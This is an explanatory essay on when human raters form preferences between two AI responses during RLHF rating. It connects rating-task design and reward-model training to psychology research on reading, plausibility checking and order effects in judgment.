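# When human raters form a preference between two AI responses as they read

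## The rating task and what it means for a preference to form

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of what the models write. Usually, a person called a rater (many papers write "annotator") reads a question and two AI-written responses, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

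The rater gives a label at the end, but the preference behind it may form earlier. It may build up word by word, or one early sentence may decide it and the rater may skim the rest. The rater may also have no preference until they have read both responses and compared them. Few researchers have observed this process. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) believed their study, *Tracing How Annotators Think*, was the first to examine how raters read while doing this task.

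### One comparison, from prompt to label

The chip company NVIDIA has published a detailed description of the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters and includes the rating guidelines. The rater sees a prompt, often preceded by earlier conversation, and two responses from different models. Responses average about 1,700 characters, which would be a little under 300 words of English.

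Before comparing the two responses, the rater checks that the task is valid, scores each response on five scales (correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness), and writes a short paragraph on how helpful each one is, without mentioning the other. The rater then judges response 1 or response 2 to be "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or selects "neither response is valid". There is no option for a tie. The rater then explains the choice in one or two sentences. Raters may look up facts with a search engine during the task.

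Other versions of the task require much less work. On the public website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, anyone can type in a prompt, read two anonymous responses side by side and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Users don't fill in scales, because the designers thought it unlikely that so many different people would follow one grading standard. The task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) falls in between. Paid participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and could add notes. These differences probably affect when a preference forms. NVIDIA's procedure encourages raters to form an opinion of each response before comparing them, whereas an Arena user can vote after only glancing at the responses.

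In the usual dataset format, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each entry contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Where several raters judged the same pair, their answers must first be combined. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, coded from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better), kept the three that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. If five raters answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the first three are kept, their mean is −1.67, and the label becomes −2. The label would be the same even if one of those three raters had favoured response 2 until its last paragraph and another had stopped reading after the first line.

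The reasons that raters wrote in NVIDIA's data average 215 characters, and about half contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". They give researchers some evidence of why a rater chose a response, but none of when the rater decided.

Raters also do not always have a firm preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 cases (68%). They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) they had rated "slightly better". The numbers are small, but they suggest that the same rater can choose differently when judging a close pair again.

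### How the label trains a model

The standard bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$ the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model "deliberately minimal": using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number. It is minimal about time, too. The two scores belong to complete responses, and there is no term for the order in which anybody read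 them.

To train a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number at the last token of the response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A token is a word or a piece of one. They run both responses through the model and compute the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over many pairs, so that preferred responses get higher scores. The language model then generates new responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In their training runs, Wang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, in batches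 of 64 prompts.

A developer can read a reward model's score before the last token of a response. The model scores every prefix, meaning the part of the response from its first token up to some point. But Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that ordinary training applies the penalty only to the final token's score, and that the earlier scores are mostly noise.

### Leaning, committing and clicking

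Suppose a rater is comparing two responses to the prompt "My basil is wilting. What should I do?" Response A is: "Check the soil first. If the top inch is dry, water the plant well and let the pot drain. If the soil is wet, the roots may be rotting, so repot it." Response B is: "Sorry to hear that! Basil is such a rewarding herb. Give it a cup of water every day and keep it out of the sun." Basil grows best in sun, and a cup of water a day could well drown it. Most raters who know this would choose A.

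"The moment the rater preferred A" could mean at least three different moments. The earliest is the first leaning, when the rater begins to favour one side. Studies of consumer choice suggest that this can happen very early. *Biased Predecisional Processing of Leading and Nonleading Alternatives* reports that when people receive information about their options one attribute at a time, they "rapidly identify a leading alternative". A leaning is easy to reverse, but it may still affect the final choice. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* describes a large body of research in which people interpret new evidence in favour of whichever option is already ahead, well before they choose. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) used this effect by arranging product information so that the first items favoured one of two equally attractive brands, and the final choices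 shifted towards that brand.

The commitment point is the moment after which further reading no longer changes the rater's choice. It comes later, if it comes during reading at all. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart, 2021) gives the idea some support from an experiment with pictures. Twenty people watched a stream of striped patches, about three a second, and judged which of two categories the stripes' angles came from. In one version they answered as soon as they felt ready. In another they had to wait for a cue, and on some trials they saw at least four more patches than they had ever taken to answer on that same sequence when free to choose their moment. The extra patches did not significantly improve accuracy. A statistical model in which people silently stop weighing evidence fitted their choices better than one in which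 they continue. However, their confidence still responded to the late patches.

If reading works anything like this, a rater could settle on A halfway through and still move from "slightly better" to "much better" afterwards. That is a big assumption, because every striped patch is the same kind of evidence, whereas a sentence can reverse the meaning of the one before it.

Of these three events, an ordinary rating interface records only the click, which is little evidence of the other two. Parés-Pujolràs, Geuzebroek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* that when an experiment makes people hold back their answer, the response doesn't show when they committed to it. A rater who decides at the tenth word but reads to the end clicks at the same time as one who decides at the end. The order of events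 can also vary. *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset* points out that people often start to act while still deliberating and revise their decision partway through the action, whereas traditional theories put deliberation first, then commitment, then action. A rater might tick A, start typing the reason, and find that the reason favours B.

A rater who consistently favours A from the middle of the reading onwards may have made a final decision, or may have stayed open to persuasion and found nothing persuasive in the rest of the text. An observer could tell whether the rater was committed only by changing the ending and seeing whether the preference changed.

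For the same reason, researchers who ask when a preference forms can be asking different questions. One is where in the text the information that predicts the label lies, which may have nothing to do with the rater's mind. If models that open with "Sorry to hear that!" tend to give worse advice, a statistician can predict from those words that response B will lose, even if the rater didn't care about them and rejected B for its advice on watering. Another question is when the rater's evaluation changes, which requires measuring the rater during reading. A third is when the rater commits to a preference. This is harder still to answer, because it depends on what the rater would have done if the response had continued differently. Researchers often use evidence on one question to answer another. De Langis and colleagues, for instance, found that raters skip more words towards the ends of responses,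 and inferred that they often form their judgments "mid-text". That is plausible, but raters may also skip words because they are bored.

### Three ways to reach the same label

The rater updates an incremental judgment with each part of the text. The rater makes a holistic judgment after reading the whole text, and it need not be a sum of judgments on the parts. A third possibility is early commitment, in which the rater updates the judgment for a while, commits to it well before the end, and reads the rest lightly or not at all.

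An example in NVIDIA's guidelines shows why a holistic judgment may differ from a sum of errors. Two responses answer the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The guidelines rank the first higher, even though it has more errors, because raters should weigh the overall effect of the mistakes rather than count them. Raters can't settle some of the other criteria, such as whether key information is missing, until they have read the last line. But these rules cover what a judgment should take into account, so a rater could follow them and still have a running opinion while reading.

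Three hypothetical raters read the basil pair at the same speed, starting with A. Each rater's leaning can range from −10 (certain of B) to +10 (certain of A). While they are still reading A, a leaning can only mean that A seems better or worse than they expect B to be.

| Time and place in the text | Incremental | Holistic | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second, after A's first sentence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
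| 8 seconds, end of A | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 11 seconds, after B's friendly opening | +2 | 0 | +7 |
| 14 seconds, end of B | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| 18 seconds, click | +7 | +7 | +7 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate three ways a preference can form. The incremental rater's curve climbs, dips when B seems warm and pleasant, and climbs again at the bad advice. The holistic rater's curve stays flat through both texts and jumps in the last four seconds. The third rater takes B's opening for padding, settles on A at 11 seconds and skims the rest, so the curve goes up and stays there. All three click A, so their labels in the dataset are identical, even though the third rater never took in the advice about the sun. If B had gone on to give an excellent answer, the first two might well have switched, but the third would still have chosen A.

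Averages can also hide these differences. If a hundred raters each jump from 0 to +7 at a single moment, and those moments are scattered across the 18 seconds, their average curve rises smoothly and looks incremental even though no rater's preference formed incrementally.

Primacy is extra weight on what a person read first, and recency is extra weight on what they read last. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues found primacy in a task where people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving from two short bursts of motion. In one experiment, the strength of the first burst had a weight of 0.26 on accuracy and the second 0.16; in another, the weights were 0.31 and 0.06. They attribute this to early commitment, where the first burst settled the decision on some trials and the second had no effect, while on other trials people used both. Averaged together, those trials look like a general preference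 for early evidence. A primacy effect in preference labels could also arise in either way. Raters might generally give less weight to what they read later, or they might decide early in some comparisons and keep using what they read in others.

When raters form a preference matters for reward models that score unfinished responses. Some designers assume that each prefix of the preferred response beats the matching prefix of the other (label inheritance), while others, like Nikulkov, want a prefix's score to be the expected score of the finished response (prefix value). Either way, if raters judge incrementally, a score for half a response might correspond to an opinion someone held at that point, but if they judge holistically, nobody had an opinion yet, and the score can only be a prediction of the one they would form after reading the whole response.

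## How readers evaluate words and sentences as they read them

Raters can form a preference partway through a response only if they evaluate the text as they read it. Psychologists have studied this on a much finer scale than a rating task allows, often by measuring readers' responses within a second of a single word. Most of their results suggest that evaluation begins before the end of the sentence, but psychologists disagree about how soon it begins and exactly what the measurements capture.

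### From the eye to the meaning of a sentence

A reader's eyes rest on a word for roughly a quarter of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another. During the fixation the reader recognises the word and begins to fit it into the sentence, working out who does what and what a word like "it" refers to. Readers often look longer at the last word of a sentence. A common explanation is that they use the time to put together the meaning of the whole sentence, though the full stop may also slow them down. If something doesn't fit, they may look back at earlier text (a regression).

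The advice in response B to the question about wilting basil is "Give it a cup of water every day." Nothing is wrong with it up to "cup of water", but "every day" makes it bad advice. A reader who knows about basil could in principle object at those words, before starting the next sentence.

The classic account of this process is *A Theory of Reading* (1980), by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. They gave people complete texts of about 150 words and related the time spent looking at each word to features such as its number of syllables, how common it is and whether it ends a sentence. They assumed that readers do all the processing they can on a word while still looking at it (the immediacy assumption) and process only the word they are looking at (the eye-mind assumption). If both assumptions hold, the time spent looking at a word is the time spent processing it. Because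 readers interpret each word immediately, they sometimes guess wrong. In "The old train the young", most people take "old" to describe a train, and have to start again when they reach "the young".

Later work weakened both assumptions. Kliegl and colleagues (1982) objected that Just and Carpenter had mixed up the effort of seeing a word with the effort of understanding it. In their own data, the time people spent on a word depended mostly on how many times they fixated it, and much less on how long each fixation lasted. A long word may need a second look simply because it is long. People can also keep moving their eyes over a text without taking it in. Schad's dissertation on mindless reading starts from the familiar experience of finishing a passage and realising that one has no idea what it said. *More than True or False* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes a current model of comprehension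 in which readers may still be connecting a piece of information to what they know, and checking it, after they have moved on in the text.

Eye movements do reflect how a reader is processing the text. Bicknell and colleagues (2020) secretly shifted the text while people read it, and found that even the exact character at which the eyes aimed varied with the reader's ongoing processing. But a long look at a word shows only that something there took time, not whether the reader liked it. This limits what eye tracking can show about raters' preferences.

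### How soon readers notice that something is implausible

Implausible words slow readers down, but experiments differ on how soon this happens. Rayner, Warren and colleagues noted in *The Effect of Plausibility* (2004) that readers looked longer at an implausible word straight away in some studies, while in others the effect was delayed. In *How Odd* (2022), unexpected words affected reading early and implausible ones only later, which fits the idea that readers first recognise a word and then check whether it makes sense.

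The delay may partly come from the test sentences. Isberner and Richter (2013), in *Can Readers Ignore Implausibility?*, review a study by Matsuki and colleagues, who made sure that their plausible sentences described typical events. Readers slowed down quickly at "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy car", compared with the same sentence about a hose. They also review an experiment by Staub and colleagues with sentences such as "The new principal talked to the cafeteria manager". Until readers reach "manager", the principal seems to be talking to a cafeteria. Readers spent longer on "cafeteria" than when "visited" replaced "talked to", and the slowdown was larger where other people had rated the sentence up to that point as odder. So these readers reacted to an implausible interpretation before the next word corrected it.

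Readers can slow down at a statement without rejecting it, however. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed in 1991 that people accept whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, if they have enough attention to spare. His evidence came from experiments in which people learned made-up facts, such as facts about an animal called a "glark", and a word on the screen marked each one as true or false. People who had to do a second task while learning them tended to misremember the false facts as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, pointed out that these people had nothing to check the facts against, because nobody knows anything about glarks.

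Their own experiments used statements that people could check. In one, 32 German psychology students read three-word sentences, one word at a time, and judged whether a certain word was spelled correctly. Some sentences were true ("Perfume contains scents") and some false ("Soft soap is edible"), but this had no bearing on the task. If a false sentence triggers an automatic "no", it should interfere with answering "yes, the spelling is correct", and interfere much less, or not at all, when the right answer is "no". With correctly spelled words, people took 893 milliseconds to answer after a false sentence and 744 after a true one. With misspelled words, the gap was much smaller.

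Isberner and Richter then tested statements that were merely implausible, such as "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber." In the plausible version, Frank has a broken pipe. They repeated the spelling task and added one in which people said whether the last word had changed colour. Abendroth and Richter used a similar colour task with claims on disputed topics such as biofuels and vegan diets for children. The table shows how much longer people took to answer after a false or implausible statement than after a true or plausible one.

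| Experiment | People | Task | Extra time to answer "yes" | Extra time to answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues, third experiment | 32 | Spelling | 149 ms | 46 ms |
| Richter and colleagues, fourth experiment | 37 | Spelling | 215 ms | 32 ms |
| Isberner and Richter, first experiment | 70 | Spelling | 113 ms | 34 ms |
| Isberner and Richter, second experiment | 67 | Colour | 31 ms | 3 ms |
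| Abendroth and Richter, third experiment | 84 | Colour | 50 ms | 37 ms |
| Abendroth and Richter, fourth experiment | 226 | Colour | about 45 ms | no significant difference |

The delay for "yes" answers appears every time, which is good evidence that people check what they read without being asked to. It is much smaller in the colour task, perhaps because people can do that task without taking in the sentence. The evidence for an automatic "no" is less consistent. In Isberner and Richter's colour task, the difference between "yes" and "no" answers was significant across people but not across sentences, although a statistical model covering both supported it. In Abendroth and Richter's third experiment, false claims slowed "no" answers almost as much as "yes" answers, which looks more like a general disturbance than a rejection. An implausible statement can also be true, since Frank might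 have had some reason to call the plumber, and Isberner and Richter themselves suggest that readers may be less inclined to accept such a statement without rejecting it.

The critical word also came last in all six experiments, so the check may be part of the extra processing readers do at the end of a sentence, rather than a response to the word itself. The cafeteria sentences don't have this problem.

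Readers sometimes check a statement against their beliefs rather than their knowledge. When Abendroth and Richter asked 50 people directly whether claims were true, they accepted 60% of the false claims that suited their own position on the topic and 29% of those that went against it. Results from the colour task were more mixed. In the third experiment, people were 26 ms slower to answer "yes" after claims that went against their beliefs, but this effect disappeared in the larger fourth experiment. False claims still clearly slowed "yes" answers when they also contradicted the reader's position, but not significantly when they agreed with it. A rater may therefore overlook an error in a response that argues for the rater's own side.

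Raters also differ from these participants because they are asked to judge correctness. *An Inkblot for Beliefs* (2019) found signs that people evaluate truth even when they have no reason to, but the effects were much larger when evaluating truth was part of the task. If that applies to rating, raters probably check more than the participants who were looking for spelling mistakes.

### Reactions to statements that readers disagree with

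A preference involves more than whether something is true. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) looked for the moment when readers disagree with an opinion. They studied 43 Dutch men, 21 from a strict Christian party and 22 non-religious voters for parties with opposite views. The men read statements one word at a time and rated how much they agreed with each one, while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. The key word came in the middle of the sentence, as in "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action."

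When the key word clashed with the reader's values, the recordings differed from those for a word that fitted the reader's values. The differences appeared 200–250, 375–425 and 500–650 milliseconds after the word. The second is an N400 effect, a dip in voltage that tends to be larger when a word is hard to relate to its context, as in the textbook example "He took his coffee with cream and dog". The third is a rise in voltage that also occurs with unpleasant words and pictures. Both groups showed the same pattern, but "acceptable" triggered it in the Christians and "unacceptable" in the others, so the words alone can't explain it.

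These results make it unlikely, at least for strong opinions on familiar issues, that people read a whole statement and then decide how they feel about it, as survey researchers had usually assumed. The differences were tiny, around half a millionth of a volt, and appeared only when averaged over many statements and readers. The main analysis left out statements on which a man gave a moderate answer or disagreed with his group. When Van Berkum and colleagues put the moderate answers back in, all three effects shrank, two by just over a third and the late one by about a quarter.

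*Task-Dependent Evaluative Processing of Moral and Emotional Content during Comprehension* (Kunkel, Filik and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic objection, that the recordings might show surprise at an unexpected word and not disagreement with it. A strict Christian who reads "In a bad marriage, divorce is an..." doesn't expect "acceptable" to follow. An earlier experiment by Leuthold and colleagues, from the same laboratory, avoided this problem by using an identical final sentence after different stories, so that the story determined whether the behaviour was right or wrong. Although people only had to read, a late rise in voltage for immoral behaviour still appeared, starting about 320 milliseconds after the critical word.

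Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, used a similar design with 33 American readers. The participants read "she sped up the car" after a sentence saying that children were crossing the road, that the car had no petrol, or that the driver was late for work. When children were crossing the road, a rise in voltage began about 300 milliseconds after "sped up". Other people's earlier ratings of how immoral each item was predicted the size of this rise, and plausibility ratings added nothing to the prediction. This is some evidence that the response reflected evaluation as well as surprise. But the readers' own ratings of the same items did not significantly predict their brain responses, which matters here because a preference label records an individual rater's opinion.

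The details vary a good deal between studies and with the task. Meng and colleagues found neither the early difference nor the N400 effect that Van Berkum and colleagues reported. *Towards Neuroadaptive Chatbots* (2025) found a small early difference for morally incongruent words but not the late rise. Kunkel and colleagues found the late rise when they asked people for an emotional judgment of stories, but a different response, at the front of the head, when they asked whether the behaviour in the same stories was moral. Any one of these signals therefore shouldn't be taken alone as the mark of disapproval. Still, most of the studies found some reaction to objectionable content within about half a second, even when nobody had asked for a judgment.

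### Text that readers can't evaluate yet

Van Berkum and colleagues also included sentences that put the opinion before its object, such as "I think it is acceptable/unacceptable that people consider euthanasia." At "acceptable", the recordings showed no difference between the two groups of words, because the reader did not yet know what the opinion was about. Readers evaluate a sentence early, but only once they have enough information to agree or disagree.

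Readers often can't judge part of an AI response until they have read further. A standard proof that there are infinitely many primes may begin "Suppose there is a largest prime number", a false assumption that the proof needs in order to reach a contradiction. A reader can't tell whether a line of code that creates an empty list called `seen` is useful until they find out whether the program later uses it to skip duplicates. An explanation may spend two paragraphs on background that turns out to be either essential or padding. In each case, a rater can withhold judgment or form a provisional one and revise it later. The cafeteria experiment suggests that readers at least sometimes form provisional judgments, but its participants needed only one more word to correct theirs. A rater reading code may have to wait thirty lines and remember what was left unresolved.

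Early reactions can also be misleading. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (2019) describes an experiment by Fischler and colleagues with sentences such as "A bee is a truck" and "A bee is not a truck". The N400 was larger for "truck" than for "insect" in both kinds of sentence, although "A bee is not a truck" is true and "A bee is not an insect" is false. It depended on how well the two nouns went together, regardless of the "not". A warning such as "Don't give basil a cup of water every day" might likewise set off some of the same reaction as a recommendation to do so, although the rater would presumably correct it a moment later.

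### What a preference needs besides these reactions

Nearly all of these experiments measured a reaction to one word in one or two sentences, whereas a rater reads two whole responses. A reaction to a word in the third sentence can affect the label only if the rater retains something of it, even if that is just a slightly lower opinion of the response.

Readers don't remember everything they react to as they read. In *How Odd*, people were better at recognising nouns later only if the nouns had been deeply implausible. Milder oddities slowed reading but did not improve memory. Abendroth and Richter describe an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts. Afterwards they believed some of the errors, even where they had first answered correctly. Any checking they did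 while reading had not prevented this. Raters answer within minutes, so they should forget less, but a rater could still hesitate at a false claim and forget it before choosing.

Readers also notice some problems more reliably than others. In a study by van Moort and colleagues, which Abendroth and Richter also describe, statements that contradicted historical fact strongly disrupted reading, while statements that conflicted with an earlier part of the same text disrupted it only when they were also factually false. If raters read in the same way, they may be less likely to notice that a response contradicts itself than that it gets a date wrong. Omissions are even harder to notice because there is no specific word for a rater to react to. Response B never mentions checking the soil, and a rater who read only B might not notice that this advice was missing.

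The rater then has to weigh these reactions. Odder or more objectionable words seem to cause stronger reactions, but the strength of a reaction is a poor guide to how much the word matters. In the Euro 2024 example from NVIDIA's guidelines, naming the wrong host city might be as jarring as naming the wrong winner, but the rater is supposed to count the wrong winner far more heavily. A reaction's weight may also depend on whether it came early or late in the text, which is a question for research on order effects.

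Finally, none of these experiments asked anyone to compare two texts, as raters do when they form a preference. If both responses are true, plausible and inoffensive, a rater may read them without any reaction that these methods would detect, and still prefer one.

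## How early and late passages are weighted in a judgment

A rater who notices bad advice in the third sentence of a response can lower their opinion immediately, or finish reading and then form an opinion from what they remember. The order of the passages can matter in the first case because the rater adjusts an existing opinion with each new passage, and in the second because some passages are easier to remember than others.

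### Judging while reading and judging from memory

*The Relationship between Memory and Judgment* (Hastie and Park, 1986) gave these two processes their usual names. People form an on-line judgment as the information arrives, updating it as they go. They form a memory-based judgment afterwards, from what they remember. Someone who overhears two strangers chatting, and an hour later has to say whether one of them would make a good programmer, has to judge from memory because they had no reason to form that opinion at the time.

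A recall test can help distinguish memory-based judgments from on-line ones. After people have given their judgment, the researcher asks them to write down everything they remember and counts the favourable and unfavourable points. If they judged from memory, those who remember more favourable points should also have given higher ratings. If they judged on-line, recall and ratings may be unrelated, because people could forget the details after using them to form a judgment. Hastie and Park concluded that memory and judgment are directly correlated in memory-based tasks and usually uncorrelated in on-line ones.

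Beauvois and Cambon (1997) describe how a reader can forget the details behind a judgment. A first piece of information leads to a provisional judgment, which the reader may remember after forgetting the information itself. A second piece then changes that judgment. A reader who is later asked which piece mattered more has to reconstruct steps they have mostly forgotten, and it is easier to fall back on a theory of what ought to have influenced them. Some of the reasons that raters write after choosing may be theories of this kind, although raters can at least look at the text again.

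A correlation in the recall test doesn't prove that people judged from memory. Hastie and Park listed several ways in which memory and judgment could be linked even when people judge on-line. An early opinion might affect which details a reader stores or later retrieves. Readers might also remember more of the details that clash with their opinion, because those details are surprising. The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that people judged on-line, either. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) compared ordinary recall with a measure meant to capture what people had in mind when they judged, and the second measure showed a link between memory and judgment that recall had missed.

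People's purpose in reading also affects when they form a judgment. McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) gave people statements about the behaviour of individuals or groups. Those who read to form an impression made their judgments as they read, while those who read to assess how comprehensible the statements were judged later from memory. Raters are more like the first group because they know from the start that they will have to choose. But a rater who checks each claim in a response with a search engine may be closer to the second, and could finish with a list of faults and no overall opinion.

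### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how order affects judgments, which they called the belief-adjustment model. It became so common in accounting research that *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the accounting studies alone. When people give a judgment after every item, the rule is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

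Here $S_k$ is the person's opinion after item number $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a rater, 0 could mean a worthless response and 1 an excellent one. The item is $x_k$, and $s(x_k)$ is how good or bad it seems to that person. $R$ is the reference point with which they compare it, and $w_k$ is the weight they give to the difference. The weight depends on the opinion they already hold:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

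The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to negative and positive items, respectively. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call the idea behind the weights a contrast or surprise effect. The higher the current opinion, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it.

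The simplest version has $R = 0$, items running from −1 to +1, and full weights ($\alpha = \beta = 1$). *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) also sets out this version. Suppose a response about a wilting basil plant contains a sound passage on drainage, worth +0.6, and a bad one on sunlight, worth −0.6. The rater starts at 0.5. If the sound passage comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the opinion rises by 0.3 to 0.8. The bad passage then has a weight of 0.8, so the opinion falls by 0.48 to 0.32. In the reverse order, the bad passage first lowers the opinion to 0.2. The sound one then has a weight of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and raises it to 0.68. The same two passages leave the rater with a low opinion in one order and a fairly high one in the other, because the later passage gets more weight each time. This is a recency effect.

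If one passage is worth $+p$ and another $-n$, the final opinions in the two orders should differ by $p \times n$, wherever the rater started. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two mild passages of +0.2 and −0.2 would give a gap of only 0.04, too small to notice. If both passages are good, order makes no difference, because each moves the opinion a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0.5, passages worth +0.6 and +0.2 lead to 0.84 in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports results that fit these predictions fairly well. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training intended to help them understand the task did not eliminate the recency effect.

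In some tasks, people compare each new item with their current opinion, so that $R = S_{k-1}$. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) describes a task in which Hogarth and Einhorn showed people a series of numbers and repeatedly asked them for the average. People seemed to store a single value and move it part of the way towards each new number. A rater who judges this way could lower a high opinion of a response after reading a passage that is only decent.

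Mild praise or weak evidence can also backfire when people expect something stronger. Barnett and colleagues had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all five sticks showed them one, and the participants knew the contestant was rewarded for one of the two verdicts. When the stick only slightly favoured the contestant's side, such as a six-inch stick for "longer", people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence leaned towards the opposite verdict, at 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Those who didn't expect this stayed at 50.1. A rater who expects a chatbot to put its best advice first might likewise mark a response down for opening with a trivial tip, even a correct one. The belief-adjustment rule with $R = 0$ can't produce this effect, because under that rule a positive item always raises the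 opinion.

For a single judgment at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a different form:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[s(x_1, \dots, x_k) - R]$$

The person now evaluates all the items together and adjusts their starting opinion once. If the basil rater averages +0.6 and −0.6, the result is 0 and the opinion stays at 0.5 in either order. If the first passage counts twice as much as the second, the rater shows primacy, ending at 0.6 when the good passage comes first and at 0.4 when the bad one does.

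The model's predictions for a mixture of good and bad items depend on the task.

| Series of items | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short (2–12 items), simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long (17 or more items) | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

The second row differs from the first because it is hard to hold many complicated items in mind until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn thought people would instead update their opinion as they went along, even if asked for it only at the end. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items as they tire or their opinion settles.

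The row that applies to a rater depends on what counts as an item. If each response is one item, the rater has read two complex items and the model predicts recency. The model predicts a pull towards primacy if each sentence is an item, because two typical responses in NVIDIA's data contain perhaps thirty sentences. Hogarth and Einhorn's rule doesn't include a way to divide continuous text into items, so it could be made to fit either result in preference labels.

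### How well the predictions hold up

Auditors revise their opinions as evidence comes in, so they were an obvious group to test. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and realistic cases. As predicted, order made no significant difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative. With two conflicting pieces, the auditors showed recency if they gave an opinion after each one, but not if they gave only a final opinion. With four pieces, they showed recency either way. This fits the idea that people fall back on updating when there is more to remember, although the increase from two pieces to four is a small one on which to base that conclusion.

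Experience doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order affected the opinions of experienced tax professionals but not those of inexperienced ones, who were swayed instead by what the client wanted.

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested the same predictions on a murder case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. In their first study, 159 people read a summary, then four pieces of evidence for the defence and four for the prosecution, with either side first. About half estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. The rest saw each side's evidence as a set and gave a judgment after each set. In this group, the order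 had no significant effect on the probability of guilt or the verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency in both groups, since the evidence was a short but complex series.

In the second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once, and the recency effect was no longer significant. If people had given later evidence more weight simply because it was fresh in their minds, the effect should have remained. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that recency came from processing the last evidence step by step. But the averages still differed in the direction of a recency effect (60.7% with the prosecution last, 55.4% with the defence last), and with so few people a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

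In the first study, people who judged piece by piece revised their opinions roughly as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would require, given how strong they considered each piece to be. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order as long as the strengths stay the same. So the recency effect arose either because small departures from the rule added up over eight steps, or because people considered the same evidence stronger when it came later.

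Another mock trial had a different result for final judgments. In Engel, Glöckner and Timme's *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (2017), people read twelve pieces of information about an employee accused of stealing from his company's safe. In the larger of two studies, with 332 people, those who read the incriminating evidence last were about 25 percentage points more likely to convict than those who read it first. This recency effect appeared even among people who gave no opinion before the end. In the smaller study, order significantly affected the estimated probability of guilt, but its direct effect on the verdict was not significant.

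The two results may differ because the evidence was presented differently. Engel and colleagues showed each piece once and didn't let anyone go back, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's participants saw four pieces together before making a judgment. Most raters' situation is closer to the second, since they have at least one whole response in front of them and can reread it. Engel and colleagues also describe a study by Kerstholt and Jackson in which people who judged only at the end showed recency if they had received background information, but not if they hadn't. Small changes to the task seem enough to make the effect appear or disappear.

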